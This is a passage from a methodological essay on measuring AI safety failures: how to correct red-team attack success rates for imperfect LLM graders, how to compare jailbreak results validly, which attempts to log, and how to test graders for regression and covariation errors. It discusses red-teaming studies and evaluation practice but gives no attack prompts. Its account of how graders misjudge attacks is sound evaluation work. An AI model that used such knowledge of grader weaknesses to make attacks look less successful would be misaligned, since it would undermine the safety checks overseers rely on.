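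An estimate of 70% is too high for most prompts with that record, since nearly all of them are risky prompts that fail half the time, but it is too low for the nerve-agent prompt. The formula gives them all the same estimate because it uses only the score and the group's average and reliability. A team that ranked prompts by their shrunken failure rates would rank the nerve-agent prompt no higher than prompts that produce mild insults half the time.

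The team should therefore not use a shrunken score to decide whether to investigate a severe failure. One harmful reply, if the grader has labelled it correctly, proves that the model can produce it. The team should read the reply and then run the prompt many more times. If it fails 20 times out of 20, the formula gives a failure rate of about 90%, and the correction hardly matters. If it passes all 20, the model may still produce harmful replies, because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row. Even a 1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 harmful replies if users sent the prompt a million times.

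Teams can also shrink a prompt's score towards the average for similar prompts instead of the average for the whole set. Broadwater and Broadwater used a related idea to decide which prompts to test further. They trained a statistical model on the results of the five-run test and the wording and meaning of the prompts, then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of this ranking contained 25% of the prompts that later failed in the 150-run test for Qwen and 19% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random. A team that tested only the top tenth would still have missed most of these failures.

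## Comparing failure rates with an imperfect grader, and how to correct for it

Running two systems on the same fresh prompts keeps luck in selection from affecting the comparison, but the comparison can still mislead if the grader makes more mistakes on one system's replies than on the other's. Those mistakes create a covariation between system and failure that is not in the replies.

### A false difference between two equal models

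Suppose models A and B each give harmful replies to 200 of 1,000 prompts, so both have a true failure rate of 20%. The grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful replies it flags, is 90% for both models. Its specificity, the share of harmless replies it passes, is 95% for model A but 85% for model B. This could happen if model B discusses dangerous subjects at length while refusing to help.

The grader correctly flags 180 replies from each model. It also wrongly flags 40 of A's 800 harmless replies and 120 of B's. The observed failure rates are therefore 22% and 30%, and ΔP, the difference between them, is 8 percentage points instead of zero.

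A significance test would not reveal the problem. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work, is below 0.0001. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the p-value would be just as low if the models themselves differed.

Checking the grader against human labels could also make it seem more reliable than it is. It would agree with accurate labels on 94% of A's replies and 86% of B's. Across both models, Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, would be 0.72, a level researchers usually call "substantial". Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on raw grader scores give too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that high agreement leaves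 little noise to hide a small, consistent bias.

The false difference depends on the grader having unequal error rates. For any one model,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

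The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. A grader with the same error rates for both groups being compared therefore shrinks a real difference but does not, on average, create a false one.

*SARSteer* (2025) presents a defence for models that take audio input and checks its safety grader on 500 replies. People who did not know the grader's verdicts found 43 false alarms and 3 missed failures. The paper concludes that its results, if anything, understate the benefit of the defence. That follows if the grader's error rates were the same with and without the defence. If false alarms were more common without it, the results could overstate the benefit.

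### Correcting the observed rates

Rearranging the formula for the observed rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected failure rate for model A is (0.22 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17/0.85, or 20%. For model B it is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15/0.75, also 20%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first posted November 2025) applies it to graders. It estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the grader have labelled.

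They also show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain point, and too low when it is above. That point is 33% for model A and 60% for model B. The relative error is largest when failures are rare. If model A's true failure rate were 1%, the grader would report almost 6%, and most of the flagged replies would be harmless.

The correction estimates the failure rate that the people who labelled the calibration set would have found. If they used a poor definition of harm, the corrected rate will reflect it.

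Very small calibration sets can produce impossible failure rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often models recommended titles that were not in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The formula gives a negative rate whenever the observed rate is lower than the grader's estimated false-alarm rate. For example, if sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and the observed rate is 8%, the corrected rate is −2.5%.

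### How many human labels it takes

A confidence interval for the corrected rate has to allow for chance in the calibration set as well as in the test. Lee and colleagues use this approximation:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate among n graded replies, t is the corrected rate, s₁ and s₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless replies in the calibration set. The 95% interval is roughly t plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples. In their simulations, with 1,000 graded replies and 200 calibration labels, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

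However, a team with 200 human labels could also estimate the failure rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier benchmark for graders.

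Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. It starts from the failure rate that people found in the labelled sample, then adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other replies − grader's rate in the sample)

If the grader flags a larger share of the unlabelled replies than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably contained too few failures, so the correction raises the estimate. The original method sets the weight λ to 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate, which brings λ close to 0 for a poor grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if the labelled replies are a random sample, even the original method has a smaller variance in large samples than the sensitivity and specificity formula.

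The table applies these methods to models A and B. People label 200 more randomly chosen replies from each model, about 40 of which are harmful. The ranges are approximate 95% margins in percentage points.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw grades on 1,000 replies | 22% ± 2.6 | 30% ± 2.8 | 8 ± 3.8 |
| 200 human labels, no grader | 20% ± 5.5 | 20% ± 5.5 | 0 ± 7.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 20% ± 4.9 | 20% ± 7.4 | 0 ± 8.9 |
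| PPI++ | 20% ± 3.7 | 20% ± 4.4 | 0 ± 5.8 |

The raw grades give the narrowest margins of error, but they are the only estimates centred on the wrong answer. The formula removes the false difference but makes the comparison less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does better than either, though it still could not reliably detect a true difference of 5 points.

The formula is more useful when the labelled replies are not a random sample. A team may deliberately label extra harmful replies because they are often rare, or it may reuse an old set with a different failure rate. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that prediction-powered inference becomes biased in such cases, while the formula does not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar contrast between the formula and a different calibration method, which the paper itself proposes. About 51% of its test items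 were positive. When 30% or 70% of the calibration set was positive, the proposed method was off by 14 percentage points, while the formula's average error stayed below 0.7 points.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected rate in that example is zero, so they cut off the half of the interval that falls below zero. By their variance formula, the same grader would need almost 900 labels if it flagged half of the replies, even with unlimited graded replies.

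A team can manage with somewhat fewer labels by choosing which kind to collect. Lee and colleagues begin with a small pilot, such as ten labels of each kind, and then collect more of the kind that contributes most to the uncertainty. When failures are uncommon, the harmless replies usually contribute most. For model B in the table, uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 63% of the variance.

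### Shared and separate calibration

Labelling a calibration set for every model is expensive, so a team may estimate the grader's error rates once and apply them to all the models. Suppose it uses the average specificity of 90% for both A and B. The corrected rates become (0.22 − 0.10)/0.80 = 15% and (0.30 − 0.10)/0.80 = 25%, so the false difference grows from 8 points to 10.

With shared error rates, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by J. J is less than 1 for an imperfect grader, so a shared correction always widens the observed difference and never reverses it. If the observed difference has the wrong sign, the corrected difference will have the same wrong sign and be larger.

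*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) shows this happening with real answers. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the methods that used separate calibration.

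| Subject and grader | True difference | Raw grades | Formula, shared | Formula, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
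| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Gemma 3 was slightly more accurate in both subjects, but the raw grades and the shared correction put Qwen ahead every time, with intervals that excluded zero. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by Qwen's J gives a result close to the −33.0 in the table, so the shared correction in effect treated Gemma 3's answers as equally easy to grade.

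Separate calibration removed the confident error, but the formula's intervals for biology were too wide to be useful. PPI++ was the most accurate overall and correctly put Gemma 3 ahead in biology, but its estimate of the lead was about three times too large. Fiedler concludes that no method fully succeeds when the grader is this poor.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model before deciding whether to share a calibration set, and reporting the difference in J with an interval. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not in maths, because the intervals for the difference in maths included zero.

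The difference in J can be zero even when the judge's errors distort the comparison between two systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% for the first system, and 90% and 70% for the second, so J is 0.6 for both. Correcting both systems with the average error rates would still give 38% and 62%. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler's checklist includes reporting both.

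Even separate calibration requires labelled replies that resemble those being tested. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often pairs drawn from different peer reviews were similar. Its calibration set contained no pairs in which people had written both reviews, and the paper acknowledges that applying the set's error rates to those pairs was therefore plausible but untested.

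### When attack success rates are comparable

Correcting for grader error helps only if the two rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, meaning the observed rates are sound estimates of those probabilities.

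A published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31% illustrates a failure of coherence. The higher score came from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request and the lower one from a single reply, so the two figures would not have been comparable even with a perfect grader.

A measurement can be invalid before any grading takes place if the requests are not harmful, because a high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. Of the other nine, they judged seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

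The definition of harm is often equally unclear. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the evaluator.

Wan and colleagues used eight evaluators to grade the same replies from two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The evaluators were a program that looks for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four GPT-4o grading prompts. For one attack method, the first author also labelled all 1,040 replies. Under the human labels and six of the eight evaluators, the two models' failure rates differed by no more than one percentage point. The other two evaluators gave larger differences, in opposite directions. The sensitivities and specificities below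 follow from the counts in the paper.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Success rate, HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Its sensitivity and specificity | 77%, 98.8% | 38%, 100% |
| Success rate, OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Its sensitivity and specificity | 32%, 97.8% | 23%, 93.1% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look safer mainly because it missed 14 successful requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look more dangerous by flagging 34 replies that human labelers did not count as successful. The phrase-matching program classified 32 of those replies as refusals. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates would have widened the difference between them under the HarmBench classifier from 2.5 points to about 4.5.

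The difference for OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the difference for the HarmBench classifier did not. The human labels came from one person applying one written standard, so some of the evaluators' "errors" may reflect different definitions. In one case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody.

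The cutoff for counting a score as a success can also change the measured success rate. With one grading prompt, Wan and colleagues found a rate of 4.6% when they counted every score of at least 3 out of 5, and 1.3% when they counted only a 5, as some papers do. They recommend that researchers state their definition of harm, report the grader's prompt, version and cutoff, and consider checking whether a conclusion holds with more than one evaluator. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers should report a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

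### Attempts missing from the record

Suppose 70% of the successful attacks in a report had a certain feature, such as being written in a particular language. This figure doesn't show whether the feature helped, because it covers only cells a and c of the two-by-two table. The next table shows three possibilities for a test in which 100 of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

| Share of the 900 unsuccessful attempts with the feature | Success rate with the feature | Success rate without it | ΔP |
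|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70 of 430 (16.3%) | 30 of 570 (5.3%) | +11.0 points |
| 70% | 70 of 700 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 0 |
| 90% | 70 of 880 (8.0%) | 30 of 120 (25%) | −17.0 points |

The same 70% could occur whether the feature is associated with success, associated with failure, or unrelated to either. A language model that is given only the successful attempts cannot tell which is the case, however well it reasons.

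Checks of graders can have missing cells too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety graders with thousands of human labels, but people labelled only replies that another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged. Most attempts fail, so labelling the rest would have been expensive. On a balanced subset of harmful and harmless replies, the four graders were right only slightly more than half the time on average. The sample probably makes them look worse than they are on ordinary attempts, because it left out the easy refusals that StrongREJECT had not flagged.

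Labels on flagged replies give a grader's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, but not its sensitivity or specificity. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by precision. In one comparison, the method with the highest raw rate had the lowest corrected rate. For models A and B, precision is 180/220 and 180/300, so this correction gives 18% for both. This removes the false difference, but both rates are still 2 points too low because the correction doesn't count harmful replies that the grader missed. If the grader missed more from one model than from the other, the comparison would also be wrong.

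Labelling a random sample of unflagged replies would provide the missing estimate of the grader's sensitivity, though not a very precise one. Of model A's 780 unflagged replies, 20 are harmful, so a random sample of 100 would contain two or three harmful replies on average. If people found one in the sample, they would estimate the sensitivity at 96%, and if they found five, at 82%.

A team should log every attempt, including refusals, technical errors and replies that the grader passed. Each entry should identify the request, the model version, the relevant features of the prompt and how many times the team tried it. It should also include the reply, the grader's version and prompt, the raw score and any human label. If the team records only a final success rate, nobody can later change the cutoff or compare results over the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run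 new experiments for their case study because earlier work had not logged enough detail.

A short script can then count the four cells and calculate ΔP with a confidence interval. A language model can write the script, but the team should not ask it to judge the link by reading the log, since models have credited useless treatments after reading lists of patients. Where there are enough human labels, the script should also correct the success rates with and without the feature separately. For example, a grader that makes more false alarms on replies in one language would create a false link between that language and success. If the team checks many features, it should test the largest ΔP again on new attempts because of the winner's curse.

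### A model that reads the finished comparison

A language model may misreport a result even when the calculation is correct. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested whether models treat evidence as all or nothing at the usual thresholds for statistical significance. They gave 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic short summaries of imaginary studies, changing only the p-value, and ran each version 100 times. They later added OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers.

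In one study, 52% of patients recovered with drug A and 44% with drug B. The models had to say whether a new patient would be more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover with drug A, or whether this could not be determined. The table shows how often, out of 100 times, some of the models chose "more likely".

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 31 | 0 |
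| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that drug A is better is about 97.55% at a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051. A cautious reader might answer "cannot be determined" in both cases, but has no good reason to give different answers. Academic researchers in earlier studies made the same mistake of changing their answer.

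Some models based their answers on the p-value even when simple arithmetic was enough. In another question, one group of patients lived 8.2 months on average and the other 7.5, and the models had to choose the most accurate summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly in all 100 trials when the p-value was 0.049 and in none when it was 0.051. When the answer options were explicitly worded to cover only the people in the study, the model was right every time.

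Adding warnings to the prompt did not reliably help. McShane and colleagues added six principles from the American Statistical Association, including one against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. On the drug question with a p-value of 0.051, GPT-4o's correct answers fell from 31 to 3 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 100 to 0. But o3-mini's rose from 0 to 37 when the prompt included only the principle about thresholds.

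These models date from early 2025 or before, and they had to reply with a single option. None was interpreting a safety test, so the evidence about how a model would read red-teaming results is indirect. A model with the same habit could report that a fix worked at a p-value of 0.049 but had no effect at 0.051, or treat two test runs as contradictory when they are not. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* gives the example of a study with a p-value of 0.005 and a repeat with 0.19, which are entirely compatible.

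Judging results by a p-value threshold would also make grader error more dangerous. The false difference between models A and B has a p-value below 0.0001 in the raw grades, so a model using the threshold would report it as firmly established. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) warns that a p-value below 0.05 does not show that a difference is real or large, and recommends confidence intervals.

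The script should therefore give the model the corrected difference and its interval, the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each system, and the number of human labels used to estimate them. Leaving out the p-value may not stop the model from judging the result by whether it crosses a significance threshold. In a few trials without a p-value, GPT-4o still produced the objection that the study did not report whether the difference was statistically significant.

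## How to test a grader for the two errors

Nobody appears to have tested a working grader for either error, but researchers have published most of the methods needed to do so, and the tests proposed here combine them. A team should run these tests with the same model version, instructions and settings as its scoring pipeline, because otherwise it would not be testing its grader.

### What counts as reproducing a human error

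A model reproduces a human error if its answer is wrong in the same direction as people's answers and its error grows and shrinks under the same conditions as people's errors do.

Many wrong answers from models do not err in the same direction as people's. Bini and colleagues sorted every answer to their classic questions into rational, human-like or other. On a question about gambles with small probabilities, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave neither the rational answer nor the usual human answer in any of 100 attempts. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes earlier work in which many of GPT-3.5's mistakes on such problems were calculation errors or wrong answers that followed correct reasoning.

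An experiment by Kahneman and Tversky shows why a grader should be tested both with and without worthless information. They told one group that a man came from a sample of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that the sample had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. With no further information, the first group put the chance that he was an engineer at 30% and the second at 70%. When they also read a description that gave no clue to his job, both groups said 50%. A model that reproduces this error would use the proportions when given nothing else and drop them when given a worthless description, whereas one that always ignores the proportions has a different problem.

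The conditions must also rule out simpler explanations. Gao and colleagues found a human-like pattern in Qwen3-32B's forecasts, for example, but random error could account for it.

Finally, showing that a grader repeats a human error requires that people make the error on the same materials. In the animal task used by Mai and colleagues, people's choices did not differ significantly from an even split. So even if the models were wrong to prefer the larger group, people did not clearly make the same mistake.

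### Human-like mistakes in 38 models

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) studies which kinds of logical mistakes models make. It uses a theory in which people reason by keeping several possibilities in mind and discarding, sometimes too early, those that don't seem to match new information. For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Then we learn that Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace, but even if Sally has a king, John could have the queen and someone else the jack.

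The researchers generated 383 new problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, and put them in invented settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory. They gave the problems to 38 models, the newest from early 2025, and used each model's Chatbot Arena rating as a measure of its strength.

Stronger models, meaning those with higher ratings, tended to have a larger share of mistakes that the theory predicted (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.0265). But the ratings were unrelated to the share of correct answers, which averaged 40.6%, and to the share of all answers that were predicted fallacies. A model can have a larger share of predicted mistakes while making fewer of them. For example, if one model makes 200 mistakes, 40 of them predicted, and another makes 100, 30 of them predicted, the second model's share is 30% compared with 20% for the first.

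The relationship is also fairly weak, and the problems tested logic, not regression or covariation. If the relationship held for graders too, human reviewers would be more likely to overlook a strong grader's remaining mistakes, because the reviewers would tend to make the same ones.

Richardson and colleagues also tested whether the order of the premises affects models, as it does people. Reversing the order turned between 20% and 88% of a model's fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and they report a significant effect for 27 of the 38 models. Regression to the mean may account for part of this, because a model that answers inconsistently will correct some of its fallacies on any second attempt and commit new ones elsewhere. The published test statistics match a count that includes the corrected fallacies but not the new ones. For example, GPT-4.5's result fits a fall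 from 25 fallacies to 8 with no new ones. Running the problems again in the original order would have shown how many fallacies disappear by chance.

### Predicting the second round

To test for non-regressive prediction, a team can tell the grader that a system answered a large set of prompts twice, with no change in between, and that the first-round scores averaged 70 out of 100. The team then asks the grader to predict the second-round score for each of ten first-round scores, ranging from 43 to 97, and fits a line relating the predictions to the first-round scores. By Kelley's formula, the slope should equal the reliability of the scores.

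The team should repeat this with several reliabilities. The table shows the slopes that four kinds of grader would produce. The third row uses persistence figures from participants in Afrouzi and colleagues' forecasting experiment, so it is only a rough guide to how people would do on this test.

| Grader | Slope at reliability 0 | Slope at 0.6 | Slope at 1 | Prediction for a score of 90 at 0.6 |
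|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 82 |
| Repeats the first score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Adjusts as people did in the forecasting task | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1 | 87 |
| Moves every score halfway to the middle of the scale | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 |

At a reliability of 0.6, the last grader's slope is nearly right even though the grader makes no allowance for chance, so the slope reveals the error only at the other two reliabilities. Setting the average at 70 instead of 50 also helps. A reply that scored 60 should then have a predicted score of 64, but this grader would predict 55.

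Models reason much better when a problem supplies the numbers, so the team should present the reliability in different ways. One version can give the correlation between the two rounds as 0.6. Another can list 40 earlier prompts with both scores and let the grader work out how closely they agree. A third can give only a warning that scores for the same prompt often change a lot. That version has no exact answer, so the team would need the comparison that Kahneman and Tversky used, in which another group converts the same scores to a different scale. If the predictions are as spread out as the conversions, the grader has ignored the warning.

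Another version of the test is closer to a grader's ordinary work. Kahneman and Tversky describe an experiment by Beyth in which statistics students read about a trainee teacher's practice lesson. Some judged the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the judgments. A grader could read one reply, rank it against the system's other replies, and predict the rank of the system's next reply to the same prompt. Its predictions should be closer to the middle than its rankings.

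Researchers have used this kind of comparison with people, and Bini and colleagues used a slope to measure perceived persistence in language models. Applying either method to a grader's own scores appears to be new.

### Asking whether a fix worked

Correct predictions don't rule out the regression fallacy, so the grader also needs a test with before-and-after results. Suppose a system's scores on 2,000 prompts average 70, and scores from repeated rounds have a correlation of 0.6. A team picks the 200 prompts with the lowest scores, which average 40, and tries a fix. If the fix does nothing, those prompts can be expected to average 70 + 0.6 × (40 − 70), or 52, in the second round.

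The team can show the grader different versions of the results and ask whether the fix worked. In the last three versions, the team applies the fix to a random half of the 200 prompts.

| What the grader sees | Second average with the fix | Second average without it | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 prompts fixed, nothing about reliability | 52 | Not measured | Impossible to tell |
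| All 200 fixed, overall average and correlation given | 52 | Not measured | No sign that the fix worked |
| 100 fixed, 100 not | 52 | 52 | No sign that the fix worked |
| 100 fixed, 100 not | 64 | 52 | The fix added about 12 points, not 24 |
| 100 fixed, 100 not | 46 | 52 | The fix cost about 6 points |

The last case is the hardest, because the scores rose by 6 points even though the fix did harm. If the second-round scores have a standard deviation of about 14, a difference of up to 4 points between the halves could be due to chance, so the team should avoid differences close to 4 points.

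For a mirrored set, the tester should start with the highest-scoring prompts, whose scores will tend to fall on a retest, and ask the grader whether an update damaged the system. Another version should make the role of chance obvious, for instance by stating that a separate coin toss raised or lowered each score by 10 points. People are more likely to allow for chance when its role is clear, so if the grader's error is like theirs, it should shrink in this version.

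The closest published precedent is *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 5,147 short cases about cause and effect. It covers ten types of invalid argument, including regression to the mean, and eight types of valid evidence, such as randomised trials. Its main results don't include a separate score for regression. Across 1,000 cases, five models identified the flaw in an argument 77% to 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they identified it and still failed to change their final answer accordingly. A test should therefore record the grader's explanation and its conclusion separately, because a grader may mention regression and still reach the wrong conclusion.

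Mentioning regression can also be the wrong answer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a case where a character identifies regression as a threat to the claim that a training programme worked. All six models endorsed the character's reasoning. The paper marks them wrong because only a control group could show that regression caused the improvement. That is fair if the character claimed that regression was the cause, but not if the character only raised it as a possibility. A team can avoid this ambiguity by asking separately whether chance could explain the change and whether the results show that the intervention worked.

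Real results would make the test more lifelike, but simulated results are better for scoring a grader's answers because nobody knows exactly how much of the change in real results comes from regression. For example, *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares versions of Llama and Qwen models and finds that accuracy mostly rose on questions where it started low and mostly fell on questions where it started high. The paper attributes part of this to regression and part to real changes, such as Llama 3.1's losses in physics.

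### Judging whether a feature matters

To test for the covariation error, a team can give the grader the results of 80 attacks on a chatbot, 40 with some feature and 40 without it, and ask how many percentage points higher or lower the success rate was with the feature than without it in these 80 attempts, on a scale from −100 to 100. Because the question is only about these attempts, prior beliefs should not affect the answer. When the two success rates are equal (a null contingency), the correct answer is in the middle of this scale, unlike on the scale Carro and colleagues used.

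| Overall success rate | Successes in 40 attempts with the feature | Successes in 40 attempts without it | ΔP | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 14 | −0.3 | −30 |
| 20% | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 14 | 2 | +0.3 | +30 |
| 80% | 26 | 38 | −0.3 | −30 |
| 80% | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 38 | 26 | +0.3 | +30 |

The grid separates a grader's ability to detect links from its biases. The grader's average answer should be 60 points higher when ΔP is +0.3 than when it is −0.3. A grader that gives the same answer to everything would show a difference of 0, even if that answer is right for the null contingencies. The average also should not depend on the success rate. If a grader's answers average 5 when attacks rarely succeed and 25 when they usually do, it shows an outcome-density effect of 20 points, in the same direction as people's.

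Each row of counts should appear once with a pairing the grader predicts and once with a pairing it doesn't. For example, a grader might predict that attacks disguised as fiction succeed more often, but not that attacks with an even number of words do. The team should check these predictions beforehand by asking the grader in a separate call without any data. A grader that makes the human error would give higher answers for the predicted pairing, even though the counts are identical.

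The team should also present each case in three formats: a table of counts, a list with one line per attempt, and transcripts of the attacks and replies. This makes 36 combinations (six rows, two pairings and three formats). If a grader answers correctly from the table but not from the list, it probably miscounted. With transcripts, the grader must also decide which attacks succeeded, so the team should record those decisions and calculate ΔP from them. If the result differs from the true ΔP, the grader misjudged some of the attacks, and residual halo might have contributed. Any difference between the calculated ΔP and the grader's answer comes from an error in judging the link.

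Every row has equal numbers of attempts with and without the feature. A follow-up could use 60 attempts with the feature and 20 without, since the illusion may be stronger when the feature is common.

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) used a similar grid to test whether four AI research agents could tell if a variable predicted stock returns. It crossed four strengths of relationship, including zero, with other properties of the data. Every agent received the same 350 simulated datasets, 110 of which contained no real relationship. Crossing conditions takes more work than changing one at a time, but it can reveal problems that appear only when conditions are combined. For this reason, Arawjo used both approaches to test statistical corrections for grader error. Null contingencies, frequent outcomes and expected pairings come from earlier experiments,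 but combining the three formats with the grader's own labels appears to be new.

### Controls

Each control removes another explanation for a wrong answer, or for a right one.

| Control | Why it is needed | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of famous problems | The model may remember the published answer | Richardson and colleagues, with invented settings |
| Reversed scales | A habit of choosing high numbers can look like belief in a link | Relabelled categories in McKenzie and Mikkelsen's study of people |
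| Shuffled order | The first few cases may create a lasting impression | Yagubyan, for pairs of answers |
| Hidden model names | The grader may favour a well-known model or its own | Ye and colleagues measured the effect of names |
| Written reasoning on and off | A forced quick answer may hide an ability the grader has | Mai and colleagues |
| Code tools on and off | A script can do the calculation for the grader | Apparently none for these two errors |
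| People given identical materials | Otherwise nobody knows whether the error is human-like | Mai and colleagues; Dettki and colleagues |

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the usual mistakes on classic tests, but warns that this does not necessarily mean they reason better. A team should therefore replace the flight instructors with an unfamiliar story and change the numbers. It should also try several wordings of the instructions. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which tested 45 models for eight other biases, found that more specific prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9%.

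Code tools change what the test measures. A correct answer produced with tools shows that the whole system works, which is what matters if the team's grader always has them. Testing without tools shows how well the model judges the evidence on its own. If the tools are optional, the team should record how often the grader uses them without being told to.

The human group should include people who analyse test results for a living, because a grader would replace them. Comparing the grader only with online volunteers could make an error look human-like even if trained analysts rarely make it.

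### How many runs

Most experiments on these errors have used about 100 runs per condition, which is enough to detect only large effects. Suppose a grader wrongly credits a useless fix in 30% of cases when the role of chance is obvious, and a team wants to know whether it does so more often when that role is hidden. With about 100 cases per condition, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% at the 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 40%, it would need about 360 cases per condition.

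Tests that use numerical answers need similar sample sizes. In Carro and colleagues' main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings had a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that much variation, a team would need about 63 cases per condition to detect a 10-point bias and about 250 to detect a 5-point one. Using the same cases in both conditions reduces the number of cases needed. If the paired answers correlate at 0.5, about 126 pairs would be enough to detect the 5-point bias.

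The slope test needs less data because each set of scores provides ten predictions. If the predictions scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 27 sets would be enough to distinguish a slope of 0.7 from the correct slope of 0.6.

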